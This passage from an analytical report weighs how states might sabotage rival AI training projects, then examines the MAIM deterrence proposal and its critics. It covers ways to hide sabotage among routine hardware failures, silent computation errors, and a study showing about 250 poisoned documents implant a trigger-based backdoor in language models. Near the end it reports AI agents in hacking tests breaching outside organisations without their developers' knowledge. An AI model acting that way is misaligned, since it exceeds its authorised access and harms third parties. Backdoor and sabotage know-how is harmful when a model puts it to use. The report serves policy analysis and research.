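| Software | At once if it crashes; slowly if it causes small errors | Usually days, once someone finds the fault |
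| Chips | At once if destroyed; slowly if merely unreliable | Days with spares; months or years without |
| Cooling | Within minutes | Days for a control fault; months for major equipment |
| Power | At once | Hours for an interruption; six months or more for a large transformer |
| Staff | At once if people die or leave; an insider may stay hidden | Months to train a replacement |
| Suppliers | Late deliveries may look like an ordinary shortage | Months or years to find or build another source |

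The longest-lasting damage is mostly easy to notice. A burned-out transformer might stop a site for half a year, but the owner would start investigating that day. Corrupted data or software could stay hidden for longer, but a developer with clean copies can undo it quickly after finding it. Cyberattacks also leave less evidence of who was responsible, so a state that wants deniability would probably prefer them, even though they would usually delay the developer less.

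A state can slow deliveries to a rival's data centers without breaking anything. American data centers depend on Chinese factories for transformers, generators and other electrical parts. Harris and Harris predict that China will quietly divert some of these parts to its own projects, and that American buyers will see only growing delays, which they can blame on high demand. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends finding out which components come from China and moving their production to more trusted countries. Slow deliveries would mostly hold up new data centers, since existing ones need only spare parts.

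### How much time an attack would cost

An attack that corrupts a training run costs developers about as many days as they take to discover the corruption and restart from a clean checkpoint. If they notice falsified results after ten days and take three more to clean the software and resume, they lose 13 days. If the attack crashes the run, they notice at once, and nearly all the lost time is spent restarting.

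If an attack destroys a fraction f of a developer's chips and replacements arrive after R days, the developer loses the equivalent of f × R days of computing at full capacity. A developer that loses 20 percent of its chips for 180 days therefore loses 36 days. The loss falls to 18 days if the replacements arrive steadily over the 180 days, and rises to 73 days if they all arrive after a year.

How long an attack delays a run depends on which chips it disables and how many the run needs. If a developer had planned to use all its chips for a 90-day run and lost 20 percent of them, it could use the rest and finish about three weeks late. If the run needed only half the chips and the attack missed them, it might still finish on time, because the company could postpone less important work instead. The delay could be much longer than the formula suggests if the attack disabled the only site big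 enough for the run, because the developer might have to wait for the repair.

An attacker might use these delays to try to erase a rival's lead in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A 36-day delay would erase about a sixth of the seven-month lead. If the chips took 180 days to replace, even destroying all of them would not erase that lead. If replacement took a year, the attacker would have to destroy almost 60 percent of them.

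One attack on one site is therefore unlikely to change who is ahead, at least at the current pace. Several attacks at once might, as Yandex's loss of three sites in a few days suggests, but that many would be very hard to pass off as an accident. The estimate also compares released models, while an attacker would care about unreleased ones. If AI systems start improving each other much faster than people can, a month could matter far more than it does now.

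An attacker could also steal a company's work before sabotaging it. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, secretly disrupt the company's work, and let Chinese companies finish the development. A short delay would be much more useful to a state that already had a copy of the model. But this plan requires deep access to the company's systems, and sabotage could expose that access while it was still providing information.

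### Hiding sabotage among ordinary failures

Large training runs often break down. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, its run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78 percent of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

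Sabotage could go unnoticed among so many failures. If failures occur at random, the total would typically vary by about 20 from one 54-day period to the next. An attacker who caused 42 extra failures, an increase of 10 percent, might go undetected because the engineers could blame bad luck or a poor batch of chips.

But developers training at this scale have to recover quickly from failures, so they save checkpoints, keep spare machines, and use software that finds the broken part and restarts the job. Meta's run did useful work more than 90 percent of the time, so it lost less than five and a half of the 54 days to all 419 failures. Another 42 would have lost it about half a day. To cause a serious delay, an attacker would have to break far more, which would give the engineers good reason to suspect an attack.

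Stuxnet's developers also hid their sabotage among normal breakdowns. But Iran had to replace every centrifuge they broke, while a failed training job can restart from its last checkpoint.

Errors that do not stop the run are more worrying. A few of Meta's interruptions came from chips that had silently produced wrong answers. An attacker who could cause such errors deliberately might spoil weeks of work while the run seemed healthy. Developers can repeat some calculations on other machines and compare the results, but fast16 defeated this check. Errors large enough to do much harm would probably show up in the model's performance.

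### Poisoned training data

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on poisoned training data. They tried to implant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

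Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. In this experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Using 100 documents did not work reliably. Many people had expected large models to be harder to poison because they assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data.

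The poisoned models in the experiment worked normally until the trigger appeared, so the attack did not slow their training or make them less capable in general. Help Net Security's article on AI sovereignty describes the result as making contamination a low-cost way to sabotage a rival, which goes too far if the purpose is delay. The experiment also did not show that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in frontier models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters, or that more complicated behavior is as easy to implant. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

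A backdoor could still cause a delay if the developer found it late. A company that discovered one after a 90-day run might decide it could not trust the model and start again, which would make L the full 90 days. More probably, it would first try to remove the behavior with extra training, at a much lower cost. An intelligence agency might prefer that the backdoor stayed hidden, since a rival's model that misbehaves on command could be useful in a crisis.

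### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

AI systems are quickly getting better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. It estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and its results from May 2026 were above that trend. Just Security reports a similar jump in tests by Irregular, a security research company. On expert-level attack problems, leading models scored almost zero until mid-2025 and 60 percent by late that fall.

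Attackers have already used some of this ability. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work against about 30 targets. Physical sabotage requires much more control over how the target behaves than spying does.

Sulmeyer concludes that AI will "significantly expand the strategic potential of cyber operations" by easing the shortage of experts. An article in Lawfare agrees that AI helps attackers, especially weaker ones, do more in less time, but finds little evidence that their operations achieve more. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* says that attackers who use automation accept a higher risk of discovery and mistakes in return for speed. It predicts that defenders will gain more in the end because AI is good at recognizing patterns in large amounts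 of data, which should help them find flaws and intruders.

The failed attack on North Korea's nuclear program gives some support to this doubt. American agents could not reach the system they wanted to attack, and an AI agent could not easily attack a system it cannot reach either. An AI agent would help most where the attacker already has access but too few people to use it, or where the target is poorly defended.

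Unlike Iran's engineers, leading AI companies can also use their newest models to search for weaknesses before a rival has anything as good. But AI now writes much of their software, and a person may never read a given line closely, so a hidden change could be harder to spot.

AI companies' suppliers are probably easier targets. Regional power companies have struggled to adopt even today's standard protections, and a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts may depend on one of them. A state with capable AI agents might therefore find it easier to cut off the electricity than to break into the AI company. Other customers could lose power too, which would make the attack more conspicuous and increase pressure to retaliate.

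## The proposal that rivals deter each other by threatening AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way to stop states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI.

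The deterrence proposal was partly a response to a plan for an American "Manhattan Project" that would build superintelligence first and let the United States dictate terms to everyone else. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said this plan needed a large American lead, which nobody could count on any longer. He also thought the project would be impossible to hide and extremely provocative.

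### The argument

The case for MAIM has four steps:

1. If one state alone has superintelligence, every rival's survival is at risk, whether or not that state can control it.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop any state that tries to get it first.
3. They are able to do so, because AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect.
4. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect rivals to disable its project, and this expectation may be enough to deter it.

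A superintelligence that its owner controls is mostly a military danger to other countries. Hendrycks's examples are AI that could locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense that works. A country that relies on those weapons to deter an attack could no longer be sure of striking back. If the owner loses control, the AI threatens everyone, including the owner's allies. So a government that believes superintelligence is possible has reason to object to a rival building one, even if it hasn't decided whether anyone could control it.

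The argument also assumes that one state could pull far ahead of the others. According to the proposal, the most likely way is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and build their own successors. In Hendrycks's example, a company with about 200 researchers might run 100,000 copies of an AI that is as good as they are and works 100 times as fast. That would be 50,000 times as much research labor, though progress would probably speed up much less, because experiments also need chips. If AI improves more gradually, a rival a few months behind might soon match whatever the leader builds, and the leader would be much less threatening.

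In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that no government could rely on a rival's promises. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by a US promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They also expect little hesitation from intelligence agencies and military hackers, whose job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

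Supporters of the proposal think AI projects are vulnerable because the most advanced models need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers that are too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have weak security against a determined state, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but spending the time and money would slow its research. These are good reasons to think a state could damage a rival's project, but it is less clear that it could stop one for long, since developers can restart from saved copies and most attacks would delay them by weeks or months.

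The threat to disable a project is deterrence by denial, and it has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose a government thinks superintelligence would be worth ten times what the project costs, and that it would get nothing if rivals disabled the project. It would expect to gain from trying unless it thought sabotage had more than a 90 percent chance of success. If superintelligence were worth twice the cost, any chance above 50 percent would deter it. The risk of losing control or starting a war lowers the value of trying, which makes deterrence easier. But the belief that superintelligence would be decisive, which gives rivals a strong reason to attack, also makes the project harder to deter.

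### The escalation ladder

MAIM's escalation ladder, a list of hostile steps ordered from mildest to most severe, starts with espionage. Spying doesn't slow a project, but it shows a government whether the project is a threat and which parts of it could be attacked. Hendrycks described the American AI industry as "basically an open book" to China and thought the United States needed to get better at spying on foreign projects.

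The next measure is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers would quietly interfere with a training run so that the finished model was disappointing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, which was also meant to make a program perform badly while the program's engineers looked for an innocent explanation. Training is a promising target for such an attack because developers can't predict exactly how good a model will be even when nobody interferes.

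If covert sabotage were too weak or too slow, a state could turn to overt cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants, accepting that the victim would know it was under attack. A further escalation would be physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. "Superintelligence Strategy" says some leaders may consider physical attacks but calls them "likely unnecessary". Hendrycks told Lawfare that missile strikes would be "pretty needless" because an attacker could disable the power supply by other means.

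The most severe step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI or escalates an ordinary military confrontation. This would be deterrence by punishment. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls attacks on the AI project itself "maiming attacks".

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the milder steps to show growing alarm before they do anything worse. However, covert sabotage is a poor warning, because if it works as intended, the victim blames a software bug and doesn't learn that a rival objects. A state that wanted to warn a rival would have to reveal the sabotage or go straight to an attack the rival would notice.

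A state could also skip steps on the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. MAIM is meant to make this less likely, but a government with few hackers and many missiles would find the upper steps easier to use than the lower ones.

### What the authors describe and what they recommend

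Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default, because states can sabotage each other's AI projects and would do so if they felt threatened enough. They propose that governments accept this situation and keep it stable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organization, emphasized the proposal. Its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* calls the paper "a call to action" and urges policymakers to carry it out.

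AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage now, but the claim that states would be willing to attack them is a prediction. Hendrycks told Lawfare that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not think China was already talking about such a standoff. No covert attack on a training run has been confirmed. Governments may already be deterring each other, but they may also not be frightened enough yet to attack, or may have kept their attacks secret.

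If states are going to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, agreed limits could prevent a war, but if they are not, urging them to prepare attacks could create the danger the proposal is supposed to manage. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *On the rationality of deterring ASI* praised the paper's candor but complained that it presented things its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

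*Superintelligence Strategy* does not call for an attack on any existing project. Hendrycks said on a podcast, quoted in the critical forum post *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, that he did not see the paper as very hawkish and was not advocating an attempt to topple China's government. But the paper does recommend preparing attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were building the next generation on their own. The proposal therefore endorses sabotage under some conditions, with a strong preference for the mildest kind that would work.

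### Measures to keep the standoff stable

The first measure is to agree on the escalation ladder in advance. If each side knows which acts the other regards as limited, it is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a war. The proposal also calls for keeping large numbers of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, because deterrence works only on people who care about the consequences.

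"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that governments have an option between missile strikes and doing nothing. This may be the measure most likely to alarm a rival. Hackers usually have to break into a system long before they damage it, and a company that found them there could not easily tell whether they were keeping access for an emergency or planning an attack next week.

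Another measure is to build data centers far from cities. Hendrycks took the idea from "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, in which planners aimed at military bases instead of cities. Remote data centers would also need separate power supplies, because disabling a plant that also served a city would harm far more people and provoke more anger.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also asks states not to fortify their AI projects against each other. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. By the same reasoning, a state that built an AI data center deep underground would look as if it were preparing to bid for dominance. The paper still recommends enough security to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but it treats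 security against a superpower as much harder and less important. Hendrycks said achieving that level of security would take years, drive out much of the workforce and make the standoff less stable.

A ban on fortifying data centers would be difficult to apply because they also face other threats. The UAE considered building data centers underground to protect them from Iranian drones, but Beijing or Washington could not be sure that the same bunkers would never protect an attempt to build superintelligence first.

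Inspections could settle some of these doubts and would help states avoid attacking data centers that only ran consumer services. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory. AI companies would resist showing rivals their code, so the authors suggest that an AI system could examine it on site and report only whether the project had kept to the rules. They call this speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that research on checking where chips are and inspecting data centers was at an early but promising stage.

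Finally, the paper raises the possibility of a joint off switch, which would make the ability to halt a rival's project part of an agreement. States would then depend less on secret access that the other side might discover and close. It would be difficult to decide who could use the switch. If either government could shut down the other's data centers alone, it might do so during a crisis over Taiwan that had nothing to do with superintelligence. If both had to agree, a state racing for dominance could refuse.

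### How far MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks told Lawfare that he chose the acronym largely for the allusion and that the two differ in many ways.

| | MAD | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
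| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it threatens | The attacker's cities and people | The AI project |
| Knowing who did it | Essential, because retaliation needs a target | Unnecessary, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

The two arrangements are most alike in that both require rivals to leave something valuable exposed, and a defense that protects one side can make both less secure.

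The analogy between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction (MAD) fails on timing. Under MAD, a government responds to an attack that has already happened, while under MAIM it has to act on a forecast of what a project will become, because waiting for superintelligence to arrive would be too late. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a training run for a superintelligence might look much like one for a better chatbot. False alarms would be more likely than in a nuclear standoff, though far less deadly.

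MAIM doesn't have to be mutual. A state needs nuclear weapons to take part in MAD, but a state with no advanced AI project could sabotage another state's and would have none of its own to lose. MAIM therefore restrains the leaders in AI more than it restrains countries that have fallen behind.

The earliest nuclear rivalry also fits the proposal poorly. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by Hendrycks and Schmidt in Time, notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years. The United States did not try to preserve that monopoly by attacking the Soviet bomb program. The Soviet Union had known about the Manhattan Project through its spies, and it copied the bomb instead of trying to sabotage the work. The two countries were allies during the war, and Soviet agents may not have been able to do much damage. But the case suggests that a state facing a rival's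 decisive weapon might prefer stealing it to sabotaging it.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider MAD a poor standard for judging MAIM and instead compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program before it could produce a bomb. This comparison fits MAIM's timing much better, but the precedent is discouraging because those efforts ended in two wars against a country that could not threaten the United States as China could.

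The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, doubts that AI rivalry can settle down as the Cold War did. He argues that deterrence became stable because the superpowers repeatedly faced the same choice. He thinks the AI race is closer to chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. His argument helps explain the appeal of MAIM, though he does not discuss it. A developer can recover from most sabotage, so each side would get further chances to respond and bargain. That advantage would disappear if a project reached superintelligence before its rivals noticed.

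### The main red line

A red line is an act meant to trigger a response. Critics complained that MAIM lacked clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that the main one was an intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research. This definition excludes people using AI to help with their research, as they do today. They reject "artificial general intelligence" as a red line because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid.

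They prefer recursion as the red line because governments could look for it, and because they expect a sudden lead and a loss of control to become most likely there. They also say that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. If it took only days or weeks, states would need an earlier red line, which inspections could help them enforce.

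Autonomy is a matter of degree, however. A company might let AI systems choose and run most of its experiments while a few people approved the results. An outside government couldn't tell whether those people were really in charge without detailed knowledge of how the company worked, and the company could keep them on partly for appearance.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept some vagueness about where the line is. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. But a power company can see when its grid has failed. With recursion, both governments could be unsure both where the line was and whether anyone had crossed it.

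*Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose a permanent ban on recursion. It says that if humanity ever attempts one, it should do so in a controlled setting, with extensive preparation and without competitive pressure. Hendrycks suggests that rivals might eventually allow it if several countries took part and shared the benefits. He also expects a narrower response to dangerous AI skills such as designing viruses. These skills would mostly help terrorists, so the United States and China would have reason to cooperate against them and little reason to sabotage each other.

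### The response from governments

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have formally endorsed or rejected MAIM. Soon after the paper came out, Hendrycks said that he had presented it to officials in Washington and that those interested in AI had received it well. His own account of private meetings is weak evidence of government policy.

In public, American policy has emphasized winning. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece that cites the MAIM paper, describes a November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. In September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter regulation, and he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins."

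The Genesis Mission is a program to use AI in scientific research, so it is not in itself a bid for superintelligence. Talk of winning also does not show that American officials would ignore a threat of sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and a Chinese planner who agreed might take that talk seriously. MAIM can restrain Washington only if American leaders believe China would act on that view, and China has not said publicly that it would.

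## Objections to deterrence by AI sabotage, and the replies

Most of MAIM's published critics accept its premise that a race to superintelligence could lead to war, but they doubt that threats of sabotage would prevent it. David Abecassis of MIRI checks the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that nobody can avoid crossing on the way to the forbidden goal, that outsiders can monitor, and that both sides can locate. The threatening state must have both the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the target's leaders must care about such harm. Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions, and he considers the lack of a usable red line the biggest problem.

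### Red lines that outsiders cannot see

MAIM's main red line is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks this leaves too little time to react, because a company could switch AI agents from writing ordinary software to doing AI research. It could also automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at the skills an AI would need for a recursion, would forbid much of the ordinary progress that MAIM is meant to allow, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too.

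Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI until its rival let inspectors in. Abecassis calls this blackmail and warns that states would resist it.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Spies would also have to follow at least a dozen American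 developers, some with several sites. And a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false reports that it was behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work even if it is vague. Courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" conduct without defining it for every case, and governments can clarify their warnings in regular talks. If talks fail, the rival will learn from the first mild attacks that it has gone too far. Delaney argues that Russia is probably more careful with its jets than it would be if it expected no response, even though nobody has told it exactly what a jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

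These examples show that a government can leave its response vague. But NATO can follow a Russian jet on radar, so the examples are less help when a government can't see what its rival is doing. Mild attacks also make a poor warning if the victim mistakes them for software bugs. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to choose a more visible red line. Abecassis suggests drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, though he accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

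### Delay against a very large prize

Abecassis also argues that sabotage can slow an AI project but probably can't stop it. He estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Malware aimed at AI chips would have to work on different makes of hardware run by different organizations, which could switch off the power once they noticed the attack. A government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world is unlikely to give up because of a delay. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is deterrence by punishment and carries a greater risk of war.

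Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a related argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its AI program if it gives in to the threat or if it defies the threat and is attacked, so it has little to lose by defying it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. That state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might choose a less dangerous method if its rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it kept fortifying its data centers and refusing to negotiate after several mild attacks, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps," which Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify.

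The RAND argument goes too far. A company that gives up a recursion can keep its data centers and continue to sell AI services, while a company that is attacked may lose the hardware too, so the threat can deter to some extent. But the difference may be only some billions of dollars, and the MAIM proposal describes the winner as gaining something close to control of the world. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in practice no state would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences if it expected the response they describe. That prediction depends heavily on steps they do not name.

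Abecassis concedes that leaders might be more cautious than his argument implies. A government may refuse a favorable gamble if it is likely to lose a huge investment or start a war. But fear of a rival can make leaders accept risks they would normally avoid.

Delaying AI becomes harder as training needs less computing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that attacks on data centers do not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. A commenter on Delaney's essay estimated that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer that lost its data center for six months could train the same model afterward with about 58 percent of the computing. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a project that small would be much easier to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum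 conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably could not halt it permanently.

### What exercises and game theory add

Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. He had not yet seen a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game whose players represent governments and other participants in the AI race. In that game, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader.

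This is weak evidence. Abecassis calls his experience "obviously a limited sample" and doesn't say how many rounds he saw. In many such exercises an organizer decides how much damage an attack does, so an organizer who expects sabotage to cause only delays will tend to rule that it does. Players also lose nothing by starting an imaginary war. The exercises do suggest that mutual sabotage is an obvious move to people who have thought about the subject.

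*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result with game theory. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND report, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, uses the same kind of game.

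Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply it to the decision about whether to race. The table gives one country's payoffs in their basic version. They treat these payoffs as a ranking, not as measurements.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for each country whatever its rival does, but sabotage could change this. Suppose each country expects to lose some points to sabotage if it races and none if it holds back. If the loss is less than 1 point, both still race. If it is between 1 and 2 points, each prefers to hold back only if it expects the other to do so. If it is more than 2 points, each prefers to hold back regardless. Moderate sabotage would therefore make restraint possible, but only between rivals that trusted each other to some extent.

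The amount of sabotage needed to deter racing depends on how valuable racing looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is less attractive than its supporters think, and they lower the payoffs to 3 for racing alone and 1 for racing together. With those figures, an expected loss of more than 1 point would make both countries hold back.

Deterrence by sabotage assumes that nobody sabotages a country that holds back. In Root's first model, both countries have reason to sabotage each other anyway. If China expected American sabotage whether or not it raced, the threat would give it no reason to stop. MAIM therefore requires a believable promise to leave acceptable projects alone, which may be harder to make than the threat.

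### Whether a rival would believe the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and nearly certain retaliation. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these and that the other three are doubtful. One of their main concerns is that fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. Because the United States has hinted at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, Chinese leaders might decide that attacking American AI projects was more dangerous than letting them continue. Washington could strengthen that fear by promising severe retaliation.

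Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American officials might assume it was bluffing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need retaliation, because a state would sabotage a project to stop it, and does not need attribution, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They also expect officials to become more willing to approve sabotage as they understand what superintelligence could do, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

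Hendrycks and Khoja's point about attribution is partly right. A developer deciding whether to start a training run needs to know how likely someone is to ruin it, and the culprit's name may not matter. Weak attribution can even make the threat more believable, since a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has less to fear. But Wildeford and Delaney also worry that, after an attack, the victim might identify the saboteur and retaliate, or blame the wrong country. A government has to consider both possibilities before it acts, and Hendrycks and Khoja's answer does not remove them.

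Mazarr's objection is strongest against a campaign to sabotage a whole country's AI industry. A rival that wanted to stop one project might need to disable only a few sites, as long as training remained concentrated in very large data centers. But if the country had several leading developers, the others could continue their work.

### Early and mistaken attacks

Arnold describes two errors that a frightened government could make. It might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and let the rival win. The second error could seem so much worse that the government would attack on weak evidence. Its rival would know this and might decide to attack first.

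Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real bids are rare. The true figures are unknown, but suppose one in 50 of the projects that an agency watches is a real bid. If the agency recognizes 90 percent of the real bids and wrongly raises the alarm over 5 percent of the other projects, only about 27 percent of its alarms will be correct. If a government attacked at every alarm, most of its attacks would hit projects that were not real bids.

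Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." One reason, Mazarr explains, is that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. So the leader would want to finish quickly, and its rivals would want to attack early.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but blame them on the AI race. In their view, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think agreed escalation steps, regular talks and inspections would make a mistake less likely.

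RAND's research on preventive war supports part of this reply. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what could push states to fight over AI that matches or exceeds human ability, either to gain its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a version of this research, says the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. That danger would exist without MAIM.

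But the same finding is also a problem for MAIM's supporters. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should make China more aware of the risks of racing and more worried about them. Greater concern might persuade Chinese leaders to negotiate limits, but it might also make them more willing to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race supplies the motive to attack. But under MAIM, states would also develop attacks in advance, and a government with an attack ready can use it sooner. Root's model also becomes less stable when he adds preemptive strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and no real case settles the question. The answer probably depends on which parts of MAIM governments adopt. Inspections and agreed limits could make a race safer, but inspections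 need a rival's consent, while states can develop cyberattacks alone, so they may end up with the attacks and not the safeguards.

### Accidents that look like sabotage

Events in 2026 suggest that a mistake could also begin with AI agents breaking into outside systems without their developer's knowledge. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

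The connection to MAIM is an inference, since most of the proposal's critics wrote before these incidents. But an escaped test agent could leave evidence much like that of a covert attack. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American AI developer during a crisis over Taiwan, American investigators might find a skilled intruder using Chinese computers and looking for AI systems. Beijing could honestly deny responsibility, but a state that had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. A government could also disguise sabotage as an accident.

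Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a government should punish if an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible. The company that ran the agents might have records showing that the attack was an accident, but it would have to find them quickly and persuade a hostile government that they were genuine.

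### If only missiles are left

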